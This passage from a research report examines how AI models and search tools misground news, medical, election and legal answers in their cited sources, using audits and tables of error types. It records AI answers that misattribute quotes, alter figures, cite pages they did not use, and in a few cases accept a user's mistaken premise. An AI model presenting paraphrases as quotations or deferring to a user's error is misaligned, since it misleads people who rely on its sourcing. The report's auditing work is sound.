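| All | 45% | 31% | 12% |

Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, and the rates for the four assistants ranged from 18% to 22%.

The sourcing figure covers missing links as well as links that don't support the claim. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and without Gemini the overall sourcing figure falls from 31% to 18%. Gemini often wrote phrases like "according to Radio France" without linking to that broadcaster. The EBU suspects that the prompt encouraged this, because every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Users who don't make such requests might see the problem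 less often.

The closest figure to a rate of grounding errors covers only answers that named the participating broadcaster as a source. Of these, 15% had significant inaccuracies in how they presented the broadcaster's material. The journalists were well placed to judge this because they were checking their own organization's reporting, but some may have been stricter than others. The share of answers with any significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the report's data aren't enough to separate differences between languages from differences between raters.

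Several of the published examples match the kinds of error defined earlier:

| Answer | What the source reports | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change intensified 25 | Researchers recorded 219 events, studied 29 in detail and found an effect in 25 of those | Altered number |
| President Zelensky called a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | The minister Yulia Svyrydenko did | Wrong attribution |
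| Police reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration | The new investigation began during his appeal | Wrong time order |
| Elon Musk's resignation as an adviser is linked to the dispute over his alleged Nazi salute | The cited photo gallery does not specifically address the salute question | Merged claim |

The first example uses only numbers from the source but applies the figure 219 to the wrong group. The EBU classifies this error as missing context rather than inaccuracy, so the EBU's accuracy rate leaves out some errors that a grounding detector should catch.

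Quotations are harder to classify. In one answer, Perplexity quoted a union leader as complaining about "drastic pay reductions", when she had said "savage pay cuts". The wording is close to acceptable as a paraphrase, but the quotation marks present it as her own words, which the source contradicts.

Other problems, including missing context and unsuitable sources (such as satire used as fact), don't correspond to a type of grounding error because they can occur in a faithful answer. An outdated answer may or may not be a grounding error. In late May 2025, three assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. A model could get this from an old passage, which would make the answer faithful but wrong, or from its training, which would make it a grounding error. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer, so it had at least some newer information.

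The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, which is too large a fall to be chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The two tests are also not fully comparable, because the first used some paid versions, while the second used free ones and probably had fewer questions about fast-moving stories.

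The EBU report includes no replies from the four companies. No later round of the study seems to have taken place, since Advanced Television's coverage of an EBU event in July 2026 still cited the 2025 figures. ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the report came out.

### Medical answers and their sources in 2024

SourceCheckup, a program by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, checks citations without a person reading each one. It works in four steps:

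1. A language model writes medical questions like those people ask online.
2. The system under test answers with links to its sources.
3. A language model splits the answer into statements.
4. GPT-4 compares each statement with the cited pages and decides whether they support it.

The first version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, appeared in February 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, it covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4's verdicts matched the consensus of a panel of doctors 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

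Depending on the model, about 50% to 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. Most of the models could not search and had to produce links from memory, so the relevant result here is the one for GPT-4 with web search. About 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements are concentrated in some answers. If they were spread evenly, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but slightly more than half of the answers were. One unsuitable page can leave every statement that depends on it unsupported.

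The program labels each claim either "supported" or "not supported", so these rates don't separate contradicted claims from baseless ones. They also measure support, not medical accuracy.

Most users would not notice these errors. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In the EBU study, some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer.

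### Election audits in 2026

The most recent audits concern the US midterm elections. Working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes NPR's report of the results. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, while Microsoft gave a general statement.

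In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. This looks like an altered number, but the retrieved page may have been out of date, as with the answers about the pope.

NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sources, published an audit of the sources chatbots cite on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. A grounding detector would not catch this problem because it does not check the choice of sources.

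### Did the search fail, or the model?

Leung and colleagues could assign errors to stages of a pipeline because they ran the pipeline themselves. Outside auditors have much less information. The three legal tools list the documents they retrieved, but not the parts they passed to the model. Magesh and colleagues used these lists to suggest likely causes of the hallucinations. A hallucination can have more than one cause.

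| Likely cause, spring 2024 | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly from the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's search often found useful cases that the model then misread, as in *Bragg*. Lexis+ AI's errors came more often from the search. When the researchers asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge. The search probably retrieved it because the plaintiff's name was Luther and the word "judge" appeared nine times in the document. The model then wrongly attributed the opinion to Wilgarten.

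Even this kind of diagnosis is uncertain. Lexis+ AI once answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines. The model may have received an excerpt that left out what the case was about, or it may have received that information and not used it.

Links are an even weaker guide, because a product may list pages the model didn't use and omit ones it did. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. Westlaw's tool sometimes did the opposite, repeating a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases marked as overruled. If so, the statements most likely to be wrong lack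 the citations users need to check them.

Providers could settle many of these questions by letting auditors export the exact passages retrieved for each answer. Auditors could then test for grounding errors directly and tell whether an error came from an outdated page or from the model misreading the page.
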